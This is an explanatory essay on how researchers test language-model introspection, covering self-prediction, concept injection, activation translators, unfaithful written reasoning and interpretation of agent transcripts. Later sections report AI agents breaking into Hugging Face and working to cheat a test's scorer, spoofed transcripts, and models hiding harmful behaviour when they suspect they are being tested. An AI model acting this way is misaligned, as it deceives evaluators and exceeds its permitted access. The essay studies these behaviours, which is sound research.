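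Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour without training, so Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new kinds of task. If the first model's predictions about itself came only from the examples, the second model should have done about as well as the first.

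| Model making the prediction | Accuracy for Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Greater ability in one model can't explain this, because the advantage appears in both directions. A shortage of examples is also unlikely to explain it, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

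Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o to answer ordinary questions more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

The models may do this by internally producing an answer and then reading off its second letter. Suppose Llama tends to continue the list with "cat" and GPT-4o with "bear". When Llama gets the hypothetical question, it internally produces "cat" and answers "a". GPT-4o has learned something about how Llama behaves, but it still internally produces "bear", which sometimes leads it to the wrong answer. Llama would then predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does, without representing anything about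 itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a similar objection, that a model may predict itself better than another model does just because the two differ in their training data or in how they learn.

A stricter test would compare two almost identical models that behave differently on the test questions, such as GPT-4o before and after a change in its behaviour. If both received the same examples of the new behaviour and only the changed model could predict that behaviour on new questions, general differences between models would be a much less plausible explanation for its success.

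The self-prediction advantage also disappears in some cases where it would be useful. Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict if Llama would change its answer when a user said "Are you sure?". Llama was correct 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, predicting Llama's behaviour, was correct 76.5% of the time. Models also failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. This would be expected if models predict an answer by first producing it internally, since a whole story is too long to produce that way.

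*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* reports a failure on another subject, but also describes a more successful case, in which researchers trained models to write insecure code and the models could then say that their code was insecure. Such self-reports are useful, but they needn't be introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition, because another model could reach the same conclusion by reading the training examples.

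### Asking about an implanted concept

Researchers can also put a known state into a model and test whether the model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with Anthropic models. To find a pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt asking about dust, then subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the pattern on some trials, and asked whether it detected anything.

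A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The report had to come before any mention of the concept, because otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from a word such as "dust" in its own output. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, succeeded on about 20% of trials, and never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

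If half of all trials contain an injection, a successful report is much more informative than a failure to report one. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate and a 20% detection rate, the probability of an injection after a report would still be 0.2/(0.2 + 0.03) ≈ 87%. If all the remaining responses to injections are denials, the probability of an injection after a denial is 0.8/(0.8 + 1) ≈ 44%, only slightly below the initial 50%. The 20% figure is also somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best layer and strength, although a slightly different prompt gave 18%.

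Lindsey tested whether the patterns simply make the model say "yes" by injecting them while asking unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The model didn't say "yes" more often. The changed prompt addressed the possibility that the model claims to detect a thought because this lets it talk about dust. Under that prompt, the model could discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so it could talk about dust either way.

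The model might still succeed without recognising that it is having a thought about dust. It could detect that something is abnormal, output "yes", and then name dust because the injected pattern makes that word more likely. Lindsey acknowledges that he hasn't directly shown that the model represents its own state. He also found that random patterns, which don't correspond to any known concept, could lead the model to report a thought. However, they had to be much stronger and did so on only nine of 100 trials.

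Several later studies bear on this explanation. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites work by Fornasiere and colleagues on models recognising random noise in their activations, and a paper by Lederman and Mahowald that calls models' introspection "content-agnostic". Noise has no content to report, so recognising it would require only noticing a disturbance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues tell the model that half the trials contain an injection, and grade detecting a thought separately from naming it. If models often detect injections but name them no better than when forced to guess, the injected word may be supplying the name without the model recognising the thought.

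Models' reports about their intentions could also be false in Lindsey's experiments. When he inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's reply and asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, the model described the word as intended. This second report depended on the model's earlier activations and not just on the text, but it was still false in the ordinary sense, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

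### Translating activations into sentences

Some systems feed a model's activations to a second language model instead of asking the first model about itself. The second model answers questions about the activations in ordinary sentences, but it may add information from its own training that the activations don't contain.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of these systems. The first model reads a text about, for instance, the United States, and the translator has to answer "dollar" when asked about the currency. One trained translator was right 64% of the time across six kinds of question. The same type of model also scored 64% when it received the original text instead of the activations. The test therefore can't show that a translator has found anything in the activations apart from what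 the text was about.

Li and colleagues then trained the first model on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and games. They did not train the translators on these biographies, and none of the translators' answers about the people were right. When they trained a translator on the biographies as well, it often answered correctly.

In the most telling test, Li and colleagues gave this better-informed translator the activations of a model that had *not* been trained on the biographies. The translator named the right favourite food 45% of the time and the right country 12% of the time. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so 12% may be little better than guessing, but 45% is clearly too high to be chance. The translator had apparently identified the person's name from the activations and answered from its own training data.

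It is less clear why the translators failed completely in the earlier test. A model that has learned someone's favourite food needn't represent it every time it processes that person's name, so the activations may not have contained the answer. In a version with fewer possible answers, a simple probe did no better overall than the translators. Li and colleagues suggest building tests where the two models would answer differently. If the translator then gave the first model's answer, and changed that answer when researchers changed the relevant activations, this would be much better evidence that the translator was reading those activations.

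### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues read words from activations without a second model. They estimated how small changes at each layer affect the activations at the final layer, averaging over 1,000 texts:

change at the final layer ≈ *J* × change at this layer

Here *J* is the table of average effects. One step in the model turns its final activations into a score for each word. Applying *J* to the current activations before this step gives a list of words that they make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

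This method finds patterns by their effects on what the model says. As Gurnee and colleagues recognise, it would therefore be unsurprising if replacing the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" changed which sport the model said it was thinking of. They needed to show that the patterns also had other effects. When a model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared internally but not in the text. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar replacements worked in 70% of 50 such problems for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

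Replacing the pattern for "spider" had its effect at an earlier stage of the computation than replacing the pattern for "8" did. This suggests that the model identified the animal and then used it to find the number. It makes it less likely that the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8", so that replacing it changed the answer directly.

A model's statements about something can also differ from what guides the rest of its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

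An investigator who relied on the model's report would conclude that it represented the passage as French, while one who looked only at its writing would conclude that it did not. Both would be partly right, because different information controlled the report and the writing. To use the report to explain the writing, an investigator would need to show that changing the state behind the report also changes what the model writes.

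There is some evidence that what a model says when asked to reflect can be connected to the representations that affect its behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour in the same situations also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. After the training, representations of words such as "honest" appeared in its activations, and removing them largely undid the improvement.

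### Reasoning on the page

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This resembles thinking aloud, except that the text becomes input for what the model writes next, so the written steps can help cause the answer. They might also be a plausible account of an answer the model reached in some other way.

Li and colleagues point to several studies suggesting that such explanations can be unreliable. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, including when it was wrong. Their reasoning discussed the content of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern, much as the people choosing stockings gave reasons other than position.

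Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depended on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. These changes altered the answer on some tasks and had little effect on others. The models were from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is still good. If a mistake inserted in one step doesn't affect the answer, the model probably didn't need that step to produce it.

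Even if the written steps do affect the answer, the model may take other steps that it doesn't write down. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent internally, in that order. In another test, they told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in its activations as it wrote the sentence.

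A researcher who reads only a model's output can also miss representations that affect its behaviour. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a model's activations when its output didn't mention any suspicion that it was being tested. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed.

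Written reasoning is probably most trustworthy when a task is too long for the model to do internally. If a model can solve a problem only by writing the steps down, and changing any step changes the answer in the expected way, the answer must depend at least partly on those steps. The steps may still leave out something else that affected the answer. A researcher can check for this by changing a part of the question that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options, and seeing whether the answer changes while the stated reasons stay the same.

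### Motives in transcripts

Researchers also use transcripts to work out why an AI system misbehaved. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder reported OpenAI's initial explanation, that the agents wanted to steal solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded in August that the agents were trying to understand how the test's scoring software worked.

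Either motive could explain the break-in, so what the agents did at other times is more useful for telling which is right. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. This seems to fit METR's account better, since agents who only wanted correct solutions would have had less reason to study the scorer for so long.

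The transcripts should be read with some caution. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages, and some of these may have been meant to persuade another agent or get its help, rather than to think aloud. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the investigators couldn't assume that every transcript accurately recorded what an agent had done.

Researchers also risk reading a motive into the transcripts and then using it to explain the same transcripts. They could avoid this by running copies of the agents in a secure simulation, giving them the solutions in some runs and a full explanation of the scorer in others. If the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the explanation should reduce attempts to break in more than the solutions do. This test is like making a food unpleasant to find out whether a rat was pressing a lever to get it.

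Even a clear result might leave open whether the agents represented "understand the scorer" as a goal or had only learned in training that examining scorers tends to help. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents to ask how the "motives" arose from training and deployment. Comparing copies of the agents from different stages of training would help answer this, particularly if researchers could find the supposed goal in the agents' activations and change it.

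*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", the secret and strategic pursuit of goals the developers didn't intend, has problems similar to those of 1970s attempts to teach apes language. It criticises the ape researchers for attributing human traits to the animals too quickly, relying too much on anecdotes, and lacking a strong theory of what they were looking for.

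In a well-known example, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed "water" because she saw water and "bird" because she saw a bird. We can't tell which from the story, however carefully someone recorded it. An experimenter would need to know how often Washoe combined signs in ways that made no sense, and whether she still signed "water bird" when the swan was on dry land.

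A transcript in which a model writes that it will deceive its developers has the same limitations. The model might be planning to deceive them, or it might be continuing the kind of story that its instructions resemble. Researchers would need to report how many runs they examined and how often such statements appeared, including when deception would gain the model nothing. They would also need to test whether the model carries out the plan after the story-like details are removed, and whether it changes the plan when deception would no longer achieve the supposed goal.
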